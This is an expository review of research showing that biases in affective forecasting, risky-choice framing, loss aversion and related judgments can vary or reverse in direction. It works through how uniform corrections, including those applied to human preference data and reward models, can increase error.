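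Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how they would feel if Obama won. Levine and colleagues asked half of them how happy they would be in general and the other half how happy they would be about the result. The wording made almost no difference. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and McCain supporters 3.01 and 3.06.

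The size and direction of the bias depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When the researchers asked about happiness in general, both groups' forecasts had been too extreme, by 0.48 standard deviations among Obama supporters and 1.44 among McCain supporters. When they asked about happiness with the result, McCain supporters' forecasts had been accurate, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, by 0.17 standard deviations. The bias among Obama supporters changed direction only because the researchers measured something different. Nothing suggests that the students asked about the result were worse at forecasting than those asked about happiness in general.

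In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked students to predict how happy they would be in general after a future election, and then asked how they had understood the question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they thought it was about the election result. These students predicted more happiness than the others.

People may answer this way because they expect the election to dominate their lives, which would still be focalism. Levine and colleagues argue instead that people misunderstand the question and answer a different one, whereas focalism means giving a wrong answer to a question one has understood. To separate the two explanations, they asked some students to predict their happiness about an exam grade, and to say whether the grade would affect their overall mood, before they predicted their happiness in general. The general forecasts became more moderate.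 After a better grade than expected, for example, the average prediction fell from 8.44 to 7.38. The added questions did not mention any other events, which favours misunderstanding as the explanation. But they may have reminded students that a mood has many causes, so the experiment does not rule out focalism.

Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies, and that analysis drew the sharpest criticism. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that it left out contrary studies, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. For studies in which people reported their feelings about an event immediately after it, Levine and colleagues had put the average overestimate at −0.01 standard deviations, and Wilson and Gilbert recalculated it as 0.50.

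*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* is a reply by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), who defended their coding and pointed out that the general question asked after a delay still produced the largest bias under either set of exclusions. They also reran one of the 1998 experiments, in which people read a newspaper story about a child's death. Forecasters who had seen only a summary predicted that their bad feeling would be 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers of the full story reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after answering two bland questions about the writing, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. A forecast of the immediate reaction can therefore look badly wrong if the researcher waits even briefly to check it. The 0.59-point gap between the forecast and the immediate reaction was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple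 comparisons, but it is too large to count as good evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about how large this error is once people understand the question, and about whether people also overestimate their feelings toward the event itself.

### Intensity, frequency and mood

Lench and colleagues tried to settle the matter by asking separate questions, before and after the event, about how strongly people felt about it (intensity), how often they felt that way (frequency), and how it affected their overall mood. They also asked the ambiguous general question for comparison. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2012 study, so this was not an independent test, but the team posted its hypotheses in advance.

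In the first study, 643 students made forecasts two weeks before an exam and reported their feelings two days after learning their grade. In the second, 706 people made forecasts three weeks before the 2016 American presidential election. They reported their feelings in the week of the election and again three weeks later. The table gives the average overestimates in scale points, with the two election reports combined.

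| What people forecast | Exam | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| Intensity of feelings about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Frequency of those feelings | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |

People forecast intensity most accurately in both studies. For the exam, students still overestimated it slightly, and their forecasts of intensity were only just significantly more accurate than their forecasts of mood. The election study measured intensity on a nine-point scale but frequency and mood on eleven-point scales, which affects comparisons of the size of the errors but not the finding that the average error for intensity was close to zero.

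The average error in the intensity forecasts was near zero, but individual errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.78 points for the election and 2.27 for the exam. Many people were therefore off by two points or more, some too high and some too low. Subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's forecast would not correct these errors.

People overestimated the election's effect on their mood by 0.84 points in the first week and by 1.76 three weeks later, as they adjusted faster than they had expected. The errors for intensity and frequency hardly changed. Lench and colleagues argue that people forecast intensity accurately because it depends on how important an event seems, which is fairly stable, whereas frequency depends on how often the event comes to mind, which is hard to predict.

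They tested these causes in three experiments modelled on the staged job interview, with a place in a paid study as the prize. In the first experiment, they rejected all 118 participants, then had some describe their plans for the next day, some relax and some describe their thoughts about the rejection. Those who described their plans overestimated how often they would feel unhappy by 0.40 points, and those who relaxed overestimated it by 0.24. Those who described their thoughts about the rejection underestimated it by 0.27, which was not significantly different from zero. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors about intensity or mood, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

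The second experiment, with 135 participants, varied the payment they stood to lose. People overestimated the intensity of their unhappiness by 1.26 points for $5 and by 0.31 for $40, and underestimated it by 0.11 for $100. Only the $5 error was clearly different from zero. In the third experiment, 121 participants were told that almost everyone was accepted or that almost nobody was, or were told nothing about the odds. What they were told changed how surprised they were by the rejection but not the accuracy of any forecast.

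Two of the averages in these experiments cross zero, which shows the bias shrinking until the researchers could no longer detect it but does not demonstrate that it reversed. In the payment results, people overestimated most when the stakes were lowest, which also runs against the pattern Buechel and colleagues found. This may be because nobody cared much about the prize. Even the $100 group rated its importance at only 2.33 out of 9, so the experiment compared events that were all fairly unimportant. Importance alone does not yet reliably predict the direction of the error.

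### A discount that fits one event and misfits another

Suppose a developer reads about the durability bias and builds a decision-making assistant that halves users' estimates of how many months something will upset them. One user expects to be upset for six months if she applies for a promotion and fails. She applies, fails and feels better after three months, so halving her forecast made it accurate. Another user expects his back pain to upset him for six months if he skips physiotherapy. The assistant counts this as three months and advises him to skip it and save the money. He does, and the pain upsets him for a year. His forecast was six months too short, and halving it made it nine months too short.

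Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, gives reasons to expect both kinds of case. In one study, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. The healthy people expected a mood of −0.4 if they were patients, a fall of 1.2 points. Halving that would give a fall of 0.6, which is closer to the observed difference of 0.1 but still too large. In another study, people expected to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. The reverse is more likely, because depression is itself a disturbance of mood, while people do not always pay attention to a disability.

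Coleman concludes that people undervalue the harm of mental illness and chronic pain. Much of the evidence compares groups of patients or asks people to imagine someone else's condition, instead of checking individuals' forecasts against their own later reports. This evidence is a good reason to distrust a uniform discount, but it does not show how often people underestimate how long their own pain will last.

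The assistant also has to know what the user means. "This will upset me for months" could mean that she will feel bad whenever she thinks about the promotion, or that she will feel bad most of the day. After the 2016 election, people's forecasts of the first kind were about right on average, even three weeks later, but their forecasts of the second kind were too high. Halving her forecast would make it less accurate if she meant the first, and probably more accurate if she meant the second. The assistant could ask her which she means.

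Both kinds of feeling can matter to a decision. Lench and colleagues give the example of someone who puts an academic career ahead of friends and health. That person may correctly predict how happy they will be to become a professor but misjudge how much difference it will make to an ordinary day.

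## Experiments on framing and on the weight given to losses

The wording of a follow-up question changed the measured direction of students' forecasting errors after the 2008 election. Describing the same options in different words can also change what people choose. This is called a framing effect.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine an unusual disease that threatened 600 lives. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. About 75% of the first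 group chose the certain option and about 75% of the second chose the gamble, according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023).

The leading explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −λ × x^0.88, where λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. If people think in terms of lives saved, 200 certain survivors are worth 106 and a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth 93, so they choose the certain option. If they think in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −195λ and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −186λ, so they choose the gamble. (These figures leave out the theory's adjustment for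 how people perceive probabilities.) λ multiplies both losses, so it doesn't affect the choice, although researchers have used loss aversion to explain framing effects. Measuring λ requires a different kind of gamble.

In 1998, Kühberger combined more than 200 results from over 100 studies of framing and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. An update 20 years later found an average of 0.52 after correcting for unpublished studies, with a range from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. Large replications of the disease problem found effects of about 0.60. Kühberger equates an effect of that size with the difference between 36% and 64% of people making a given choice.

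Other kinds of framing have weaker or less consistent effects. Health campaigns, for example, can describe either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, and the average difference in persuasiveness is only about 0.10 standard deviations. In one review of messages about sustainable shopping, positive framing worked better in twelve studies and negative framing in ten.

A framing effect violates the rule that a choice should not depend on how the options are worded. As in the mug experiment, the inconsistency does not show which group is making the mistake. Only the difference between the groups has a direction. In the standard effect, people gamble more when the options are worded as losses than when they are worded as gains, so the effect reverses if they gamble more under the gain wording.

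This difference can exist even when most people in both groups make the same choice. Kühberger imagines an experiment in which 33% of people choose the certain gain and 10% choose the certain loss. The description changes the share of people who choose the certain option by 23 percentage points, although most people gamble in both groups. A developer who looked only for a change in the majority's choice would miss the effect.

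### Stating one half of an outcome

Besides using different words ("saved" or "die"), the two descriptions of the certain option report different parts of the outcome. The gain version mentions the 200 survivors but not the 400 deaths, and the loss version does the reverse. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested how much of the framing effect comes from this mismatch.

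A description can state the good half of an outcome, the bad half or both. Since this is true of both the certain option and the gamble, the problem has nine versions in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, which can be paired in 81 ways. DeKay and Dou recruited 906 people online and 521 students. Each participant saw one of the 18 versions in four stories, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The framing effect grew, disappeared or reversed depending on which gain and loss versions were compared.

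In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults who resembled the national population on most measures, and got almost the same results. The table shows how often people in this larger sample chose the gamble.

| Descriptions | Gain version | Loss version | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
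| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Complete and matched | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Mismatched to enlarge the effect | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
| Mismatched to reverse the effect | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

With the numbers from the original problem, the complete gain version describes the certain option as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". In the loss version, 200 people do not die and 400 die. Both versions also give both possible results of the gamble.

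In the gain version of the reversing pair, people choose between "400 people are not saved" and a one-in-three chance that 600 people are saved. This wording gives only the bad part of the certain option and the good part of the gamble, and most people gamble. In the loss version, people choose between "200 people do not die" and a two-in-three chance that 600 people die. Now the certain option has the attractive description, and most people choose it.

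DeKay and Dou predicted these shifts with a simple score. An option's description gets +1 if it states only the good half, −1 if only the bad half and 0 if both. Subtracting the certain option's score from the gamble's gives +2 for the gain version of the reversing pair and −2 for the loss version. The score predicted people's choices well, but it implies no framing effect when the two versions state the same halves. Prospect theory does not predict the shifts, since it does not specify how people value a statement such as "400 people are not saved".

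The framing effect persisted when the descriptions matched. In DeKay's sample, people gambled more in the loss version for all nine matched pairs, by between 2 and 20 points, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Every reversal therefore came from changing which halves the descriptions stated. Switching from "saved" to "die" had a smaller effect, always in the same direction.

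When the descriptions were complete, the effect was about two-fifths of its standard size. Earlier researchers had usually found no effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison. DeKay and Dou's first estimate came from 97 people, whereas the replication had 477 and also varied which option came first.

Part of the standard effect may not be an error. Someone who reads that "200 people will be saved" could take it to mean at least 200, since the description omits what happens to the other 400. On that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble in the gain version and, by the same reasoning, worse in the loss version. Complete descriptions remove the ambiguity, so the 10-point effect that remains is harder to justify.

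DeKay suggests that the remaining effect arises because some phrases are milder than others. "400 people are not saved" sounds less bad than "no people are saved", which makes the certain option more attractive in the gain version. "200 people do not die" sounds less good than "no people die", which makes the gamble more attractive in the loss version. Adjusting the score for these differences accounted for the remaining effect. DeKay had not planned that analysis, but the revised score also fitted the two earlier samples better than the previous versions did.

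These results make it difficult to correct for framing with one number. Suppose a developer tries to cancel the standard effect by adding 24 points to the share of people choosing the gamble whenever the options appear as gains. With complete descriptions, this changes the framing effect from +10 points to −14. With the reversing pair, it widens the gap between the groups from 41 points to 65. To choose the right correction, the developer would need to know which halves of each outcome the rater had read about.

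Each participant saw only gains or only losses, so the experiments measure average differences between groups. A 24-point effect could mean that the loss version moves 24% of people toward the gamble and nobody away, or that it moves 34% toward it and 10% away. Economists often rule out the second possibility by assuming that a frame moves people in only one direction, but they cannot test that assumption with these data.

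### Measuring the weight of a loss

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers usually measure it with a coin toss that could bring either. If someone weighs each dollar lost λ times as heavily as each dollar won, they should accept a 50/50 gamble when

gain > λ × loss

A person with λ = 2 is indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble with equal chances of winning $10 and losing $5. A person with λ = 1 accepts any gamble that makes money on average. People with λ below 1, whom economists call loss tolerant, also accept some gambles that lose money on average. A meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates put the average λ at about 1.96.

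If the standard is to weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1), loss aversion and loss tolerance are biases in opposite directions. That standard is disputable, because someone who turns down a favourable bet may simply dislike losing. But a system that treats loss aversion as an error needs some such standard, and it has to determine whether a person's λ is above or below it.

### The dispute over reversing loss aversion

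Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, proposed that λ depends on the other amounts people have seen. Under their theory, decision by sampling, people judge an amount by its rank among comparable amounts. In an earlier experiment, the possible gains went up to $40 and the losses only to $20, so a $10 loss and a $20 gain each ranked about halfway up their range. If people go by rank, these two amounts should feel equally large, which implies a λ of 2, close to the 1.93 that the experiment found.

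Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses, setting each maximum at either $20 or $40. Each of 358 online participants accepted or rejected 64 hypothetical gambles. The median λ was 1.79 when gains had the wider range, 1.00 or 1.02 when the ranges were equal, and 0.88 when losses had the wider range. In a repeat with new participants, the corresponding medians were 1.59, 1.01 or 1.02, and 0.81. The pattern was similar in a laboratory experiment where participants played one of the gambles for a tenth of the stated amounts. When the range of losses was widened further, to $60, the median was 1.01, so loss aversion disappeared but did not reverse.

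Walasek and Stewart's (2018) follow-up, *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, gave less support to their earlier result. It again varied the ranges of gains and losses, with about 100 people in each condition, and used a model that allowed for diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts. People were loss averse in both conditions. The median λ was 1.58 when gains had the wider range and 1.34 when losses did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

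They also tried measuring the share of all possible gambles that a person would accept, a measure that does not depend on λ. On this measure, the range affected choices in all four of the 2014 experiments, but a clear reversal remained in only one. To separate rank from range, they kept the smallest and largest amounts fixed and changed how many amounts lay near each end. This changed the share of acceptable gambles by 7 to 12 percentage points in three experiments, whereas the theory had predicted 54. Rank probably matters, but much less than it would if people compared amounts only with other amounts in the experiment.

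André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, raised a more basic objection: the 2014 study estimated λ from different gambles in different conditions. Someone who values every amount, won or lost, at its square root treats gains and losses identically. For this person, each extra dollar adds an average of about 0.14 to the value between $6 and $20, but only about 0.10 between $12 and $40. A model that assumes each dollar counts the same will therefore make this person look more sensitive to whichever side has the smaller amounts. It will estimate a λ of about 1.4 when the gains are larger, 1 when the ranges are equal and 0.7 when the losses are larger, so loss aversion seems to disappear and reverse even though the person's preferences stay the same.

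André and de Langhe then looked only at the gambles that appeared in every condition. The differences in λ disappeared.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted this point in their 2021 reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but noted that people were still much more likely to accept the same gamble when the other losses on offer were large than when the other gains were large. The person with the square-root values would not do this, so the choice of gambles for the analysis cannot explain the difference.

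The disagreement is now about whether people gave losses less weight or became more willing to accept gambles of any kind. Walasek and Stewart originally tried to separate the two explanations by estimating a general tendency to accept along with λ, but later found the two estimates too closely related for accept-or-reject choices to distinguish them reliably. The reply goes further and argues that λ is too unstable to be useful. When the three researchers randomly split a large set of risky choices in half and estimated each person's λ separately from each half, someone who ranked among the most loss averse in one half could rank among the least in the other.

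André and de Langhe suggested another way to separate the explanations, by checking how quickly people reject more gambles as the stakes rise. Greater loss aversion should make rejections increase more steeply, but the increase was equally steep in all conditions. This suggests that the ranges changed people's general willingness to gamble, not the weight they gave to losses. *How (Not) To Test Theory with Data*, a rejoinder to the reply, maintains that the reply offers no new evidence about where loss aversion comes from or how stable it is.

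Other researchers have found that loss aversion depends less on context. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, found loss aversion at both small and high stakes after controlling for diminishing sensitivity and for how people weigh probabilities. Some earlier studies had reported that it disappears when little money is at stake.

There is therefore weak evidence that context reverses loss aversion, but fairly strong evidence that it changes which gambles people accept. Raters may approve a risky plan more readily when they judge it among plans with large possible losses than among plans with large possible gains. If a developer bases a correction on judgments from the first setting, it could be wrong for the second, whether or not λ has changed.

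### People who give losses less weight than gains

Differences between people provide better evidence that attitudes to losses vary in direction. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a choice between nothing and a 50/50 gamble between winning $10 and losing $12. The gamble loses $1 on average, yet 60% of people took it. Ignoring diminishing sensitivity, that choice implies a λ below 0.83. Only 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh took the same gamble.

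Chapman and colleagues asked 87 experts to predict these results. On average, the experts guessed 31% for the students, which was close, but 30% for the general public, which was half the true figure. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the gamble themselves.

The researchers also estimated λ for each person using 20 questions, which a program chose based on the person's earlier answers. By this measure, 57% of the public were loss tolerant. In two other representative samples, with a shorter set of questions, 47% and 55% were loss tolerant. In the corresponding student samples, the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. The program initially assumed that people were strongly loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3, so this assumption is unlikely to have exaggerated the number of loss-tolerant people.

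André and de Langhe's objection could apply to these individual estimates, because the program gave people different questions. But everyone saw the gamble over $10 and $12, so differences in their answers to it cannot come from the researcher's choice of gambles. Chapman and colleagues also used fixed lists of gambles, which produced similar estimates and a similar gap between students and the public.

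Some participants may have accepted the gamble because they weren't risking their own money. To make losses possible, the survey gave people points at the start of each section, and they could lose only those. But the public was more cautious than the students when there was nothing to lose. Only 39% of the public preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, compared with 49% of the students. If the public had simply been careless with free money or fond of gambling, they should have taken this gamble more often than the students too.

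Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock, and they kept more of their assets in stocks. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more loss averse, which helps explain why experiments on students had given a misleading picture of the general population.

Based on previous research, a developer might halve the weight that users seem to give to losses. This would be right for a user with λ = 2, but it would reduce a λ of 0.8 to 0.4. An assistant using that figure would accept a 50/50 gamble to win $10 or lose $24, when the user would have refused to risk more than $12.50. Some methods for training language models likewise assume that everyone is loss averse.

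Measuring λ separately for each user would make the correction's direction right more often than a universal correction would, but it would still be wrong for many people. Two estimates of the same person's λ, taken about six months apart, had a correlation of 0.38. Of the people who were loss tolerant in the first survey, 71% were loss tolerant in the second, and 67% of those who were loss averse remained so. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, since the population divides roughly in half.

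### Preferring to give up what one has

The mug experiment is an example of the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. Many researchers attribute the effect to loss aversion, since giving up the mug feels like a loss. Most people in Chapman and colleagues' samples showed an endowment effect, but it was not correlated with their λ. A person's λ, measured from choices about coin tosses, is therefore a poor basis for correcting the price they ask for a mug.

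The endowment effect can reverse for things people don't want. In 2007, Brenner and colleagues asked people to imagine facing either a speeding fine or a course at traffic school. People tended to prefer whichever they had not been given. In 2016, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köhler found the same reversal for tedious tasks, such as sorting confetti, when the choice was hypothetical. When people had to do the task they chose, they preferred to keep the one they had.

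In *Reversing the endowment effect*, Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2018) suspected that the reversal depends on how closely people compare the options. They gave each of 200 participants one of two gambles, a 40% chance of 30 cents or an 80% chance of 15 cents, and offered to swap it for the other. For half the participants the money was a possible bonus, and for the rest it was a possible deduction from their pay. When participants could not see the other gamble, the odds that they kept their own were 2.9 times as high for bonuses as for deductions, and those facing a deduction tended to swap. When they could see both gambles, the difference disappeared unless there was a ten-second time limit.

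The reversal may reflect expectations more than ownership. In a further experiment, Pryor and colleagues used a practice gamble to lead people to expect something better or worse than what they then received. People who expected better tended to swap even a desirable gamble, and people who expected worse tended to keep even an undesirable one. Swapping a known deduction for a hidden alternative may also be sensible, since the alternative could easily be less bad, in which case a developer would have no error to correct.

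## How much error a correction in the wrong direction adds

Correcting for a bias can make judgments worse, even when the bias is real. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show by how much. Their raters, answers and scores are invented, so they show what would follow from a given bias, not how common that bias is.

### The largest correction that still helps

If a judgment equals the true value plus a bias b, and a developer subtracts a correction c, the remaining error is b − c. When a rater overstates an answer's quality by 10 points, subtracting 6 leaves an error of +4, subtracting 10 leaves none, and subtracting 15 leaves an error of −5, which is still smaller in size than the original. The correction reduces the error only if c has the same sign as b and is less than twice its size.

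A correction with the wrong sign adds its full size to the error. Suppose a rater understates quality by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points to correct for a presumed overstatement leaves the score 20 points too low, doubling the original error.

The same condition applies when climate scientists measure a model's bias against past weather and subtract it from the model's projections. Maraun (2012), in *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature*, pointed out that this correction makes a temperature projection worse only if the future bias is less than half the past one. Nobody can yet observe the climate of 2070–2099, so Maraun treated one of four regional models as reality, corrected the others against it, and then swapped their roles. Corrections based on 1970–1999 improved the projections on average. They could still increase the error in some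 places, such as around the Barents Sea in winter, probably because the models disagreed about how much sunlight sea ice reflects.

A correction in the right direction can also be too large. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained a small language model on comparisons by raters who favoured longer answers. They measured how much better the model predicted the raters' picks when the two answers differed clearly in length than when they did not. Without a correction, the difference was 12 percentage points, a sign that the model had learned to favour length. A mild length penalty changed the difference to −5, so the model now favoured shorter answers, but less strongly than it had favoured longer ones. At the strength its designers had published, the penalty changed the difference to −18, a stronger preference than the original. The ideal difference is not necessarily zero, since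 the longer answer is sometimes better.

### When the direction varies from case to case

Suppose that a share p of cases have a bias of +b and the rest have a bias of −b, as when raters are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Subtracting b everywhere removes the error from the first group and doubles it in the second. The mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, is b² before the subtraction and 4b²(1 − p) after it, so subtracting b lowers it only if p is above 3/4. If 70% of the questions are hard, the correction is right for most questions but still raises the mean squared error by 20%.

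A smaller correction does better. Subtracting c from every judgment gives

mean squared error = b² − 2bc(2p − 1) + c²

which is lowest when c = b(2p − 1), the average bias across all cases. That leaves an error of 4b²p(1 − p). The table shows the results for a bias of 10 points.

| Share of cases with bias +10 | Error with no correction | Error after subtracting 10 | Best fixed correction | Error after best fixed correction |
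|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 160 | 2 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 8 | 36 |

When 60% of cases have a positive bias, even the best fixed correction removes only 4% of the squared error. To choose that correction, the developer also has to know the share of positive cases where the system will operate, which may differ from the share in a pilot study.

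The 3/4 condition depends on squaring the errors. If a 20-point error is only twice as bad as a 10-point error, the full correction helps whenever p is above 1/2. The 3/4 condition is appropriate when large errors do disproportionate harm.

The two biases may also differ in size. Subtracting the same amount in every case reduces the mean squared error only if that amount has the same sign as the average bias and is less than twice its size. If half the cases have a bias of +10 and half have −5, the average bias is +2.5, so subtracting more than 5 increases the mean squared error.

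The same arithmetic applies to a conditional correction that has to guess the direction. Suppose a program labels each question hard or easy and moves the judgment 10 points up or down accordingly. Here p is the share of questions it labels correctly. At 80% accuracy the mean squared error falls from 100 to 80, but at 70% it rises to 120. At 80% accuracy, moving judgments only 6 points would reduce the error further, to 64.

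When researchers measured loss aversion twice, six months apart, about 70% of people showed a bias in the same direction both times. If everyone's bias were the same size and the second measurement were exact, a full correction based on the first would add more error than it removed. But the second measurement was also noisy, so people's attitudes toward losses may be more stable than the 70% figure suggests.

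### Comparisons between two answers

Comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so a bias toward assertive answers cancels when both answers are assertive. Ferrara and colleagues rely on this. In their model, pairs in which both answers or neither have the suspect feature give evidence only about quality, and pairs in which just one has it also give evidence about bias.

Suppose that on an easy question, an assertive answer is worth 1.0 and a hedged one 0.6. Raters mark the assertive answer down by 0.5, so the hedged answer leads by 0.1. Because raters had overrated assertive answers by 0.5 on hard questions, the developer subtracts 0.5 from every assertive answer. This lowers the assertive answer's score to 0 and widens the hedged answer's false lead from 0.1 to 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, raters judging by the true values would pick the assertive answer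 60% of the time. The biased raters pick it 48% of the time, and the correction lowers the implied rate to 35%.

A correction can "amplify" a bias by increasing the average error, putting more pairs in the wrong order, or making a system behave worse once developers optimise it against the scores. These effects do not always occur together. In the example, the error in the lead doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, but the order was already wrong before the correction. If the assertive answer had been worth 1.3, the raters would have put it ahead by 0.2 and the correction would have put it behind by 0.3. Subtracting 0.5 from both answers could increase the average error but would leave the order and the chatbot's behaviour unchanged.

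*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length often improve a reward model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better but reduce it on pairs where the longer answer is better.

### Stretching compressed judgments

One rule can undo some reversals without anyone having to label the cases. Compression pulls a true value t toward a middle value m, so that

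judgment = m + w × (t − m)

where w is between 0 and 1. To recover t, the developer stretches the judgment away from the middle: t = m + (judgment − m) / w. With m = 5 and w = 0.8, as in the example of the student and the quiz, a score of 9 becomes a judgment of 8.2 and a score of 1 becomes 1.8. Stretching turns them back into 9 and 1. The rule raises the first judgment and lowers the second, which no single offset could do.

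Compression may explain many errors about the make-up of a population. People greatly overestimate the size of small groups, as YouGov found again in a 2025 survey of 3,906 Americans, and they underestimate large ones. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, propose that people think about shares as odds and compress the logarithm of those odds:

log odds of estimate = γ × log odds of true share + (1 − γ) × log odds of middle value

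With γ = 0.5 and a middle value of 50%, people who know the true shares report 25% for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 75% for one that makes up 90%. Squaring the reported odds undoes this, since 1 to 3 becomes 1 to 9.

Landy and colleagues fitted this model to a survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries. The estimates typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from the model's predictions by only 6. In a larger European survey about the foreign-born population, the differences were 9 and 5 points.

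The remaining errors often had the opposite sign. For example, people in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, but in most countries they did so by less than the model predicted. An analyst who stretched these estimates and then lowered them to offset an exaggerated fear of immigration would be making the second correction in the wrong direction.

Stretching requires the right middle value. If w = 0.8 and judgments are compressed toward 7, but the developer stretches them around 5, every result is too high by 0.5. For example, a true value of 6 yields a judgment of 6.2, which the developer stretches to 6.5. This mistake is easy to make because the middle value can differ from the value people say they expect, as it did in Moore and Healy's quizzes.

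Stretching also magnifies random error, so it can make one person's estimate worse. Averaging several people's estimates reduces the random error but not the compression. Suppose n observers judge the same quiz score with the same expectation and independent errors, using the variances from the student's example. The mean squared error of their average is 0.32 + 1.28/n before stretching and 2/n after it. Stretching therefore increases the error with one or two observers and reduces it with three or more.

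Some errors do not come from compression. In experiments reported in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), 45% of the faces shown were Black, but participants estimated on average that more than 50% were. Compression toward a middle value of 50% or less cannot produce that result. Kardosh and Sklar think minority faces are easier to notice and remember, though they accept that compression contributes to many survey errors. If the average estimate were 52%, correcting for compression by squaring the odds would raise it to 54%, further from the true 45%.

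Compression does less harm in comparisons. If w and m are the same for both answers, the better one still scores higher, but by a smaller margin, which has the same effect as a lower β. The order can change only when raters compress one answer more than the other. With a middle value of 5, an answer worth 9 gets 7.0 if w = 0.5, while an answer worth 8 gets 7.4 if w = 0.8. Raters who are less sure how to judge the better answer may therefore prefer the worse one.

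### Subtraction and down-weighting

Down-weighting, unlike subtraction, never reverses a majority. If the developer reduces the weight of all the votes on a question equally, a split of 48 to 52 keeps its proportions, and the only loss is information.

The danger comes from weighting votes for the two answers differently. Suppose a program has learned from hard questions to count each vote for an assertive answer as a tenth of a vote. On the easy question, 48 of 100 raters correctly pick the assertive answer. Their votes now count as 4.8, so the hedged answer's share of the total rises from 52% to 92%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the hedged answer a false lead of about 2.4, four times the lead that subtraction produced. Down-weighting can also overturn a correct majority of 70 to 30, because the 70 votes would count as only 7.

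For a single pair of answers, counting each vote for the assertive answer as 0.61 of a vote has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from that answer's score, because the natural logarithm of 0.61 is about −0.5. A developer who down-weights votes therefore still needs to know the direction of the bias, unless the weights don't depend on which answer the rater picked.

Ferrara and colleagues' method adds an estimated bias to the formula during training, so votes that agree with the presumed bias change the model less and votes against it change the model more. If the presumed bias has the wrong sign, the least reliable votes, those that agree with the actual bias, change the model most.

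### Why more data does not help

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which stress changes raters' picks. If 20% of judgments come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer, that kind of answer's overall share of picks rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgments doesn't reduce this bias, and the system learns the biased average more precisely. In the Bradley–Terry model, an increase from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the answer's score lead over the alternative. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured whether stress biases preference data in this way.

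Adding raters may not be enough to determine the direction of a bias, because people who work under the same conditions tend to make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A pilot study with these grouped raters would get the direction of a 3-point shift wrong about a third of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for 1,000 independent raters.

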